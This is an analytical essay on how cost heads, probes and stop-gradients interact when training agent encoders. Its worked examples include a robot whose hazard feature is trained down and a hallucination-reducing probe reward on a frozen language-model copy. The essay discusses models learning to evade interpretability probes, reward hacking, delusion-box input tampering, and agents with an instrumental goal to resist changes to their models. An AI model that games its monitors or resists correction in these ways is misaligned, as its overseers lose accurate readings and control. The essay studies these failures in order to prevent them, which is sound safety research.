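Blocking the actor and critic losses from training an encoder can remove the only signal that keeps it informative. Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer (2025) tested this in *JEPA for RL* on Cart Pole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The encoder turned the last three video frames into 64 features and learned to predict its own next features, using a moving-average target that passed no gradient. They ran each of four arrangements five times, for 100,000 steps.

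| Self-prediction loss | Actor and critic gradients reach the encoder | Extra term that rewards variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Limited learning |
| Yes | Yes | No | Best and fastest learning |
| Yes | No | No | Collapse, with no improvement in reward |
| Yes | No | Yes | No collapse, but much slower learning |

Holding the target fixed did not prevent collapse in the third arrangement, where every input ended up with the same features and the self-prediction loss was low. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the encoder was a vision transformer and the predictor was not kept at a stationary point. Some encoders recovered with longer training. The fourth arrangement shows that the stop-gradient doesn't cause collapse if another term keeps the features varied, but variance alone was a poor substitute for a signal from the task.

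Kenneweg and colleagues used PPO, whose critic learns from labels and whose actor uses the critic's estimates only as numbers. The gradients that helped therefore didn't include the direct path from a score to the features, so this isn't evidence for letting a cost head's score train the encoder. The study also always blocked the actor's and critic's gradients together, so the results don't show which mattered.

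Ni and colleagues trained agents on grid-world tasks with Q-learning, which has no separate actor, so their results concern the labelled value loss alone. The agents learned much faster when this loss also trained their self-predictive encoder than when the encoder learned only to predict features and recorded rewards. A builder can keep this benefit by blocking the score loss and leaving the labelled losses connected.

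### Selection without a gradient

Blocking the gradient doesn't remove the advantage of reporting a low cost. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish an absent incentive from a hidden one. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the measured performance. It is hidden if the learning algorithm behaves as though it were absent, and changing the algorithm can then reveal it.

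In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. The best prediction for each in the current round is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first less variable in the next round, which lowers later errors. The gradient of the current error doesn't include this later benefit, and ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited it.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to make the distorted prediction, even though the loss and its gradient were the same as before. Learners that happened to predict a high number had smaller errors when the algorithm compared them, so it copied them.

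The same thing can happen when designers choose between training runs. Suppose an engineer trains 20 encoders for the robot with the cost gradient fully blocked, and the errors in their average hazard readings are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. If the engineer keeps the encoder with the lowest reported cost, its readings will be about 0.9 too low on average. Repeating the selection on altered copies of the winner would push the error further in the same direction.

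The policy can influence the encoder through the data it collects, even when no cost gradient reaches the encoder. Suppose 5% of the robot's images show heaters, and the anchor loss on each of those images would rise by 1 if the encoder stopped representing heaters, raising the average loss by 0.05. Once the robot has learned to avoid heaters, they might appear in only 0.5% of images, and the same change in the encoder would raise the average loss by only 0.005. The anchor is then ten times weaker for heaters. Keeping a fixed share of heater images in the training data would prevent this.

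The policy also affects which features an encoder learns by self-prediction. According to a result Murphy describes, linear encoders trained under a fixed policy learn the main patterns in how states follow one another under that policy. A variant that models each action separately removes this dependence on the policy.

Correlations in the data can reveal a hidden incentive even without an outer loop. In another of Krueger and colleagues' tests, cooperating lowers an agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its reward on the next round by 1. An agent trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, but a Q-learning agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent usually repeated its previous action, the delayed reward for cooperating tended to arrive when it was cooperating again, and training credited that reward to the current action.

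Other losses can also carry the cost's signal around a stop-gradient. If the cost trains the world model to predict less hazard, and an anchor loss keeps the encoder's features close to the model's predictions, the encoder's hazard feature will fall one step later. A critic can have a similar effect if its labels come from the frozen head's readings. Once the encoder underrepresents a heater, the critic's labels are also too low, and training the encoder to predict them reinforces the error. And if the actor has a second connection to an early layer of the encoder, the actor's loss can change that layer without passing through the blocked output.

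Changing the score used for selection is a more direct remedy than blocking another gradient. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider agents that could get more reward by altering something their designers want left alone, such as a user's preferences. Their method scores each action as though that part of the world had developed without the agent's influence.

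In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path. Pushing the person into a river and taking the short path earns 10, while the long path earns 1. The path-specific score is computed as if the person stays on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

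The robot's engineer could apply the same principle when choosing between runs by scoring each run from thermometer readings. A new encoder that underreported heat would then not get a better score because of that error. A stop-gradient can't prevent the error from improving the score, because it changes how training computes a gradient, not how the score is calculated.

Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that the protected quantity won't change. Farquhar and colleagues say their approach is safe only if that quantity is stable, meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to harm it. They tested the approach in a simulated recommendation service, where users become more interested in the topics they see. When population-based training selected recommenders by the path-specific score, users' preferences drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. But they still drifted, and even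 random recommendations caused some drift.

Even if the cost cannot influence the encoder by any route, training on other tasks can still change the encoder's features. The robot's hazard feature, for example, could shift away from the meaning that the frozen head relies on.

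## Is a head's score safer as a reward than as a loss to differentiate?

A head's score is safer as a reward, because a reward can only make actions the agent already takes more common. Differentiating the score also gives a direction for changing the features that improves the head's output without changing the behaviour. Using the score as a reward is only partial protection, since it will still reinforce an action that fools the head if the agent ever takes it.

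### Two terms in one derivative

Suppose an agent in situation x takes action a with probability π(a | x), and a head gives the result a score R(a). The average score is

S = Σ π(a | x) R(a)

where the sum runs over the possible actions. Training can change the probabilities. If the head reads features from a trainable encoder, training can change the scores as well. The product rule gives the slope of S with respect to the weights:

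∇S = Σ π(a | x) R(a) ∇ log π(a | x) + Σ π(a | x) ∇R(a)

The first sum, the action term, changes how often the agent takes each action. REINFORCE estimates it from sampled actions and uses R only as a number. The second sum, the feature term, changes the score each action receives while the agent's choices stay the same. In this term, ∇R(a) is Jᵀg, the gradient of a score loss.

The warehouse robot's score is a cost, so training tries to lower it. Suppose the robot is equally likely to stay beside the heater, where the heat reading is 2, or to back away to where it is 0.5. With w = 1, the head's costs are 6 and 1.5, which average 3.75. The action term makes backing away more likely, and if the robot always backs away, the average cost is 1.5. The feature term lowers w without changing the robot's choices. With a step size of 0.01, w falls from 1 to 0.9625 and the average cost falls by 0.14.

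The feature term can make a heater look cold using only the head's slope, without any example of one that already does. The action term weights each action by its probability, so an action the robot never takes contributes nothing.

Suppose the robot has a third option, pointing its camera at the floor. The heat reading drops to 0.2 and the cost to 0.6, though the robot hasn't moved. If the robot does this once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 100 attempts has only about a 10% chance of including it. For a simple policy that stores one adjustable preference per action, the average update to each preference is proportional to π(a | x) × (S − C(a)), where C(a) is the action's cost and S is now the average cost. The update towards backing away is about 360 times as large as the update towards pointing the camera at the floor.

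The camera trick still has the lowest cost. Once the robot nearly always backs away, the average cost is about 1.5. An attempt with a cost of 0.6 is better than that average, so training will reinforce the trick whenever it occurs.

The action term can also change the features if the actor and encoder share weights, because ∇ log π passes through the actor into the encoder. It changes them in whatever way makes well-scored actions more likely. For example, if the robot backs away more readily when its hazard feature is high, rewarding it for backing away raises w, and the reported cost goes up. Such changes can make the head inaccurate, but they don't systematically lower the reported cost. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of this debate, credits Taufeeque and colleagues with the same point about language models, which is that policy-gradient methods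 don't directly push a model to change its internal features to fool a head.

Using the score as a reward still puts indirect pressure on the features, especially in language models. The words a model writes become part of its input and affect its later features, so it can change the head's score by writing differently, without changing how it encodes a given text.

### Separating beliefs from rewards

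AI safety researchers have long warned against training a model on the output of tools that read its internal features. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees that the straightforward version of such training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, but argues that the human brain uses a version that avoids the most obvious failure.

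Byrnes uses the example of compassion, where a person can feel distress on learning that a distant friend is suffering, even though nothing in view has changed. He concludes that the brain's reward must depend partly on what the person believes, much as a head's output depends on features.

In his account, beliefs and desires are separate. Beliefs improve through prediction, while reward trains desires, which he models as a linear function that takes a thought or plan and outputs a number for how good it seems. The belief that a friend is suffering can lower the reward, but the reward doesn't directly update the belief, so no gradient makes the belief less accurate to raise the reward. The feature term in the equation above is missing here. DreamerV2 is similar in that prediction trains its encoder and the policy's gradient stops at the actor.

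One reader replied that the brain's reading of beliefs may be robust because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful for many purposes. Byrnes answered that usefulness keeps the model accurate but doesn't preserve its connection to the reward. He suggests that people who find social reactions overwhelming can learn to direct their attention so that they avoid the reaction while still understanding that someone is angry. Navigation might likewise keep information about heaters accurate in some of the robot's features, while the hazard feature, the only one the cost head reads, stopped reflecting it.

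Another reader doubted that the brain has such a mechanism for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states. If that reader is right, compassion is weaker evidence that the design works, but the argument about gradients doesn't depend on neuroscience.

More importantly, Byrnes wrote on 13 February that his earlier claim, that the reading creates no gradient that directly undermines its own accuracy, was oversimplified. If a probe for deception lowers the reward, the agent's beliefs might already include two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the probe. Prediction wouldn't create or favour the undetected plan, but if the agent tries it by chance, the reward makes the agent more likely to repeat it. A plan that only partly avoids detection could also receive slightly more reward than the others, and training could then gradually improve it. Byrnes still considers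 the design much less obviously doomed than the straightforward version for language models, because the reward can't directly change the structure that prediction has built.

Applying this to a language model is difficult because the same weights hold its knowledge and shape its behaviour. A reader suggested gradient routing, which restricts a training signal to chosen weights, so that a reward based on internal features would update only the weights responsible for desires. The reader added that such weights may not exist, and that creating them might make the model less capable.

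### What does training reinforce first?

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses an example to examine how often a reward would reinforce evasion instead of better behaviour. In the example, an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 sampled attempts at a task as cheating. Because the probe is accurate, few of the other 16 can be cheating that it missed, so training mostly reinforces attempts in which the model didn't cheat.

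The essay contrasts this with adding the probe's output to the loss and differentiating it. Cheating probably depends on many parts of the network, while the probe measures a single direction in the features. It is much easier for gradient descent to rotate that representation slightly than to rebuild the circuits that produce the cheating, so the probe's output falls and the cheating continues.

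The argument about sampled attempts holds at the start of training, but the mix of attempts then changes. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts, 495 are honest, 500 are cheats that the probe catches, and 5 are cheats that it misses. If training eliminates the flagged attempts and reinforces the rest equally, cheating falls from 50.5% of attempts to 1%, but the probe misses all the cheating that remains. If cheating also earns more task reward than honest work, the undetected share will keep growing.

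*Steering RL Training* (2025) reports that models trained against detectors sometimes improve their behaviour and sometimes learn to exploit the detectors' flaws. The LessWrong essay says its own reasoning probably fails against a superintelligence that deliberately works out how to subvert the probe.

In a reply to a reader, the essay's author ranked four arrangements from least to most favourable. They appear in that order here, with the weakness that each leaves:

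| Use of the head's score | Does its gradient change the features to improve the score? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| As a loss, differentiated through the head | Yes | The score improves while behaviour stays the same |
| As a reward, with the head reading the model in training | No | Training reinforces lucky evasions, and the features drift under the head |
| As a reward, with the head reading a frozen copy | No | Training reinforces outputs that mislead the copy |
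| As a reward that trains desires but not beliefs | No | Training reinforces lucky evasions, and beliefs keep changing under the head |

The ranking is based on argument, and the order of the last two is debatable. Separate beliefs can still be updated to cover new things, but a frozen copy always gives the same reading for the same input.

### A probe on a frozen copy

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has tested the frozen-copy arrangement on a language model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false factual claims, known as hallucinations. Checking every claim with a web search would make training very expensive, so they trained probes, small heads that read the model's internal features, to predict what the check would find.

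Gemma wrote long answers to about 21,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out about five million checkable claims, searched the web for evidence, and labelled 23% of the claims unsupported. The team used these labels to train one probe to locate claims and another to estimate whether each was false. When the second probe flags a claim as likely false, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it and writes a short follow-up.

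Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the follow-up. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, which the original Gemma generates as text. The policy-gradient algorithm then makes follow-ups with high rewards more likely.

During training, the reward probes read the features of the original Gemma, which never changes, and not those of the Gemma being trained. With y for the text, f₀ for the original model and v for the probe, the reward is

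R(y) = v(f₀(y))

Neither v nor f₀ contains a weight that training can change, so for any given text the feature term is zero. The model can raise its reward only by writing different text. The robot's design freezes only the head, whereas Goodfire's also freezes the network in front of it. The text also passes no gradient back, because its words are sampled. If the output were an image, a gradient could pass through the frozen copy into the generator, as in direct reward backpropagation.

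The copy also protects the reading from ordinary drift. Suppose the robot's engineers save the original encoder, with w = 1, and later training for other tasks lowers the working encoder's w to 0.5. Beside the heater, the same head now outputs a cost of 3 on the working encoder but still outputs 6 on the saved one. However, the saved encoder keeps the blind spots it had when it was saved, so the robot can still get a falsely low cost with either encoder by pointing its camera at the floor.

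### What the hallucination results support

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model on 999 new prompts. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 percentage points of this reduction to the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. They attribute another 35 to inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 are from false claims that the corrections and retractions themselves resolved.

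Much of the gain didn't require reinforcement learning. Without it, Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. The full system also used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 candidate follow-ups, so the 10 points are the clearest measure of what training changed in the model.

The model improved while making almost as many checkable claims per answer as before training (63.4 compared with 63.6). Its scores stayed within a point of the original's on nine of ten standard benchmarks and fell by two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The team estimates that computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818, compared with about $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

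During training, follow-ups fixed or retracted a growing share of false claims, as judged by Gemini and not only by the probes. This is good evidence that the model was not merely learning to write text that misled the frozen copy. But Gemini had also supplied the probes' labels, using the same prompts and tools, so the probes could have learned Gemini's mistakes, and the evaluation would have missed them. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

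They also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They chose the best of 32 follow-ups twice, once by running the probes on the original model's features and once on the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's summary of the paper, takes this as a sign that training changed the model's behaviour far more easily than its representations.

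That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. The reward came from the copy, so the trained model could gain nothing by changing its own features. The test shows that ordinary drift over 360 steps was too small to change the probes' ranking, in a comparison with one training run. It doesn't show that the ranking would have held if the reward had depended on the features being trained. The main results include no run of that kind, so they can't show how much the copy contributed. Prasad and colleagues say that the model might learn to evade the probes with further optimisation.

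In Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, chief scientist Thomas McGrath accepts that simply backpropagating through a probe makes the probe ineffective while the unwanted behaviour continues. But he reports that the frozen-copy reward remained effective over billions of tokens (word fragments).

Protecting a reading is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested internal features of Octo, a robot-control model, as a source of reward. The features were related to the task and its outcome. Using them to choose among candidate actions, without any training, produced much higher internal reward than choosing at random, but the robot didn't succeed more often. The warehouse robot's designers would have to show that a lower hazard reading goes with less actual heat, whether they use the score as a reward or as a loss.

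### What is still unknown?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the field should settle these questions by experiment. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, separates differentiating a probe's score, which provides "strong gradient signals on how to break it", from using the score as a reward. He lists several things that he doesn't know:

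- How much harder a probe is to break when the model gets no gradient through it.
- Whether a new probe would work on a model that has trained against a frozen one.
- Whether this training also damages other tools, such as activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's internal features.
- Whether training on internal features makes anything possible that existing methods can't easily do.

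Nanda expects gradient descent to find the solution that is easiest to learn. A probe therefore doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking it is harder than learning the intended behaviour. For the robot, backing away from heaters has to be easier than the camera trick. If all its deliveries are beside heaters, the camera trick becomes easier by comparison.

One of Nanda's readers guessed the opposite, that backpropagating through a probe will probably defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning may find ways of thinking that escape many probes at once. The reader then saw a reason to doubt this, since a standard reward model is itself a language model with a linear head on its last layer. Developers have therefore long used something very like a probe as a reward, apparently without ruining their ability to interpret models. Byrnes likewise treats a probe and an extra output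 head as the same thing.

People also disagree about whether to retrain the head, as image-generation teams do between rounds. Nanda worries that refitting a probe every 100 steps or so would teach the model to form features that no probe can read, whereas a frozen probe could probably be replaced by a new one after training. Another reader objected that if a new linear probe can still read the model's features after they shift once, another new probe can probably read them after the next shift. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on the model to make its features unreadable to any probe.

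Many critics object mainly to losing an independent check. If developers train against the tool they would have used to inspect the model, a clean reading afterwards could mean either that the model behaves well or that its features are hidden from the tool. McGrath proposes using one set of fast interpretability tools in training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for testing. He concedes that if all the tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent things, they may all fail at once.

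Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Developers could use these calculations to test claims about how strongly a reward favours evasion over honest work.

Developers can also keep the head's score out of the update. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect cheating by AI agents, and proposes using them to pause runs in progress and to find and repair the tasks that invite cheating. The robot's engineers could likewise inspect the camera when the reported hazard suddenly falls. They would still have to avoid simply keeping whichever version of the robot raised the fewest alarms.

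## What follows for an agent with a hard-wired cost?

A hard-wired cost fixes how an agent scores its features, but the encoder determines what those features represent. If the encoder changes, the agent can come to pursue something else even though its cost module is the same. LeCun's 2022 design faces this risk if a builder uses the cost's gradient to train perception, which the paper permits but doesn't require. Later planners built on his ideas don't train the encoder through the cost, but their cost is the distance to a goal image, so they don't test a hard-wired one.

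### Four uses of the cost gradient

In LeCun's design, the gradient could revise a plan or train the actor, the world model or perception. Suppose the warehouse robot's heat reading is 2 and its encoder is accurate, with w = 1, so the hazard feature h is also 2. The actor proposes backing away far enough to lower the reading by a = 0.5. The world model predicts the next hazard feature as k × (h − a), which is 1.5 when k = 1. The frozen head triples this to give a cost of 4.5.

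The predicted cost can fall to 3 in four ways, with different results once the robot has moved:

| What the gradient changes | Change that lowers the predicted cost to 3 | Heat reading after the move | Cost the robot then reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | a rises from 0.5 to 1, this once | 1 | 3 |
| The actor | a rises from 0.5 to 1, here and in similar situations | 1 | 3 |
| The world model | k falls from 1 to 0.67 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
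| Perception | w falls from 1 to 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

In the first two rows, the robot ends up somewhere cooler if the world model is accurate. Otherwise, the search may choose an action that lowers the predicted cost but not the actual one. The next observation then reveals the mistake, although a trained actor will repeat it until further training corrects it.

A world model trained on the cost predicts a safer future than the robot gets. After the move, the predicted feature is 1 and the observed feature is 1.5, an error of 0.5. LeCun suggests using the next observed state as the world model's target. Training with that state as the label would push k back up.

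The same check barely works when perception has changed. The encoder now turns the reading of 1.5 into a feature of 1.125, so the prediction of 1 is wrong by only 0.125. The world model can remove this error by learning that backing away lowers the feature by 0.375 instead of 0.5. Its predictions then match the observations exactly, but the robot still underreports every heater by a quarter.

### What trains perception in the 2022 paper

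LeCun's training procedures avoid this problem because perception learns by prediction. In the version he favours, one extra loss term keeps each feature varying across a batch of examples, and another discourages features from duplicating one another. Training the policy module to copy planned actions changes only that module's parameters. LeCun writes that reward "plays a relatively minor role" when most of the system's parameters are trained by predicting observations.

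In the sentence that allows the gradient into perception, LeCun doesn't specify which purpose applies to which module, so the sentence doesn't commit him to training perception on the energy.

A less obvious route is through the configurator, which adjusts the perception module's parameters to extract the information relevant to the current task. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into subgoals. If a builder trained it to lower the energy, it could learn settings that make perception less sensitive to heat, even with the encoder's weights frozen. LeCun warns that letting the configurator adjust the intrinsic cost in complex ways could make the agent's basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control. The same caution should apply to letting it adjust the features that the cost takes as input.

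### Why an immutable cost can change its meaning

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. One predictive model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1, rather than state 2, as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If an agent switched from one model to the other, a fixed reward function that takes these numbers as input would encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the environment had changed. Everitt and colleagues note that further training of the model can cause such a change, so it can happen without a gradient from the cost.

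Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, encountered the same difficulty. He imagined one part of the intrinsic cost as a network trained on human ratings of video and then frozen. A reader pointed out that LeCun's cost takes its input from perception and the world model, not from raw video. Byrnes asked in reply how an immutable module could read variables that self-supervised learning keeps changing. He also expected labelling to become harder, because the right label for someone who feels physically well but is distressed depends on which of the two states the features represent.

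The reader proposed making the world model learn very slowly, perhaps changing little over any five-year period, so that people and their monitoring tools could keep up. This helps only if someone uses the time to recalibrate the cost or reject the new encoder. A hazard feature that shrinks by 1% a month still loses 45% of its size in five years. A slow encoder would also take longer to learn about new hazards.

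LeCun's paper contains the parts of a better remedy. Several of his proposed cost terms are bodily measurements, which a thermometer or battery gauge can feed directly to the cost, bypassing the encoder. Planning also needs future readings, which only the world model can supply. LeCun suggests adding heads that learn to predict task-relevant variables from the predicted features. One such head could predict thermometer readings for the hard-wired formula to score.

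He proposes these heads to make the features more useful, not to protect the cost. They would need new labels for as long as the encoder kept learning, and they suit only costs that an instrument can measure, which excludes a person's distress.

### Planners that keep the cost out of training

The best reply to the worry about LeCun's design is that perception can learn entirely from prediction, with the cost affecting only plans and actions. Recent planners show that this can work. They are based on his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the features of missing or future input instead of its pixels.

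In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues (2025) trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder learned to predict the features of hidden patches, with a stop-gradient on a moving-average target. The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, without rewards.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and looks for actions a that minimise

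E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

P gives the predicted features after those actions, s is the arm's current state, and z and z_g are the features of the current image and the goal image. The energy E is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted features and the goal's. V-JEPA 2-AC searches by repeated sampling, as TD-MPC2 does. The robot then carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

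Of the four uses, V-JEPA 2-AC keeps only the search for a plan. It uses the energy just to rank actions, so no gradient from the energy reaches any weights. In reaching tests in labs absent from the training recordings, the robot arm came within 4 cm of its goal.

This separation doesn't require a frozen encoder. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains its encoder and predictor together from pixels. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) explains that this training uses no reward and that the loss prevents the encoder from giving every observation the same features. The distance to the goal matters only during planning. *CARE-WM* (2026) describes the same arrangement.

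Keeping the cost out of training doesn't make the plans safe. LeWorldModel predicts a single outcome for each action, so a route across ice can look good even if the agent might fall through, and by then it is too late to replan. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* therefore samples several possible futures for each plan.

Some newer designs let a policy loss train the encoder. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one encoder both to predict the next features and to support a policy that learns by flow matching, which turns random noise into actions like those in the training data. The policy loss is labelled because the data supply the actions. During planning, LeWAM uses the learned dynamics to evaluate sampled actions.

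A goal-image cost also handles drift better than a hard-wired one, because the same encoder processes both the goal and the current observation. If drift rotates all the features, the goal's features rotate with the observation's, and the squared distance between them stays the same. The robot's hazard head reads one fixed slot, so the same rotation can change its output.

Shrinking one feature can still change the plan. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) describes a planner that ranks actions by squared distance in feature space. Suppose plan A ends at the right temperature but 1.5 units from the goal position, while plan B ends at the goal position but 2 units too hot. Their squared distances are 2.25 and 4, so the planner chooses A. If the encoder halves its temperature feature, B's squared distance falls to 1 and the planner chooses B.

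*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) keeps the encoder and world model fixed and learns the cost. The standard cost gives equal weight to 256 image patches with 1,280 features each, whether or not a patch matters to the task. LeCun's intrinsic cost does the reverse, because the designers fix the cost while the encoder keeps learning. A builder who wanted a hard-wired hazard cost could instead train and freeze the encoder first, then fit the cost to its features and test it. But the encoder couldn't then learn to represent anything new unless the builder fitted and tested the cost again.

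It is unclear whether LeCun still plans to use an immutable cost. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI. In October 2026 he said in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering can control the risks from AI agents, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. That statement doesn't show whether a cost gradient would reach perception in AMI's agents.

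### Agents that corrupt their own inputs

AI theorists had studied a related failure long before LeCun's paper. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box", which lets an agent replace the observations it receives from its environment with any it chooses.

An agent that maximises reward can program the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do so if it thinks the probability that it has such a box is above 1/(2 − r), and possibly at a lower probability. Here r is the average reward it expects without using the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

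An agent whose goal is defined by its observations also uses the box. So does an agent rewarded for predicting its inputs, because it can make the box produce predictable ones. A self-predicting encoder that collapses during training reaches a similar result without any box. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent doesn't keep using the box, because it can't learn about the outside world from observations it has written itself.

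Everitt and colleagues study a broader version, which they call RF-input tampering (RF means reward function). The agent changes how its observations relate to the things that matter for the task, in ways its designers didn't intend. In their example, an agent earns reward for moving diamonds to a goal area, but it can earn more by adding fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Ordinary changes of view, such as turning its head, don't count as tampering.

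In both accounts, the agent's actions cause the corruption. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. A score loss can corrupt the encoder without either condition. If engineers disconnected the robot's motors and trained it on old recordings, each training step would still lower the hazard feature. The robot would have made no choice, and inspecting its plans would reveal nothing wrong.

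A robot capable of long-term planning might have a reason to resist this training. Everitt and colleagues show that when the reward function is fixed, an agent that considers its own future changes may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. A future version of the robot that parks beside heaters would have a high cost when judged by the robot's current features. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that lacks this goal because it plans as though its current model will choose all its future actions. Neither way of planning stops a training algorithm from changing the encoder.

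Both problems arise in a proposed remedy for the delusion box, which is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Hibbard. Under this scheme, the agent gains nothing by taping a picture of a diamond to its lens, because it knows that the diamond is only a picture. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate one would fail in much simpler ways, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

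LeCun's intrinsic cost is also computed from a learned estimate of the world, so it could gain the same protection against deliberate tampering by the agent. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent's beliefs remain interpretable, at least in principle, if the agent doesn't tamper with its model. But training perception with the cost's gradient would change the model without any tampering by the agent, and would favour beliefs that give a lower cost.

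A builder therefore needs two kinds of test. Giving the robot a chance to cover its camera would show whether it chooses to corrupt its inputs. Running stored images with known temperatures through each new encoder would show whether training has done so.
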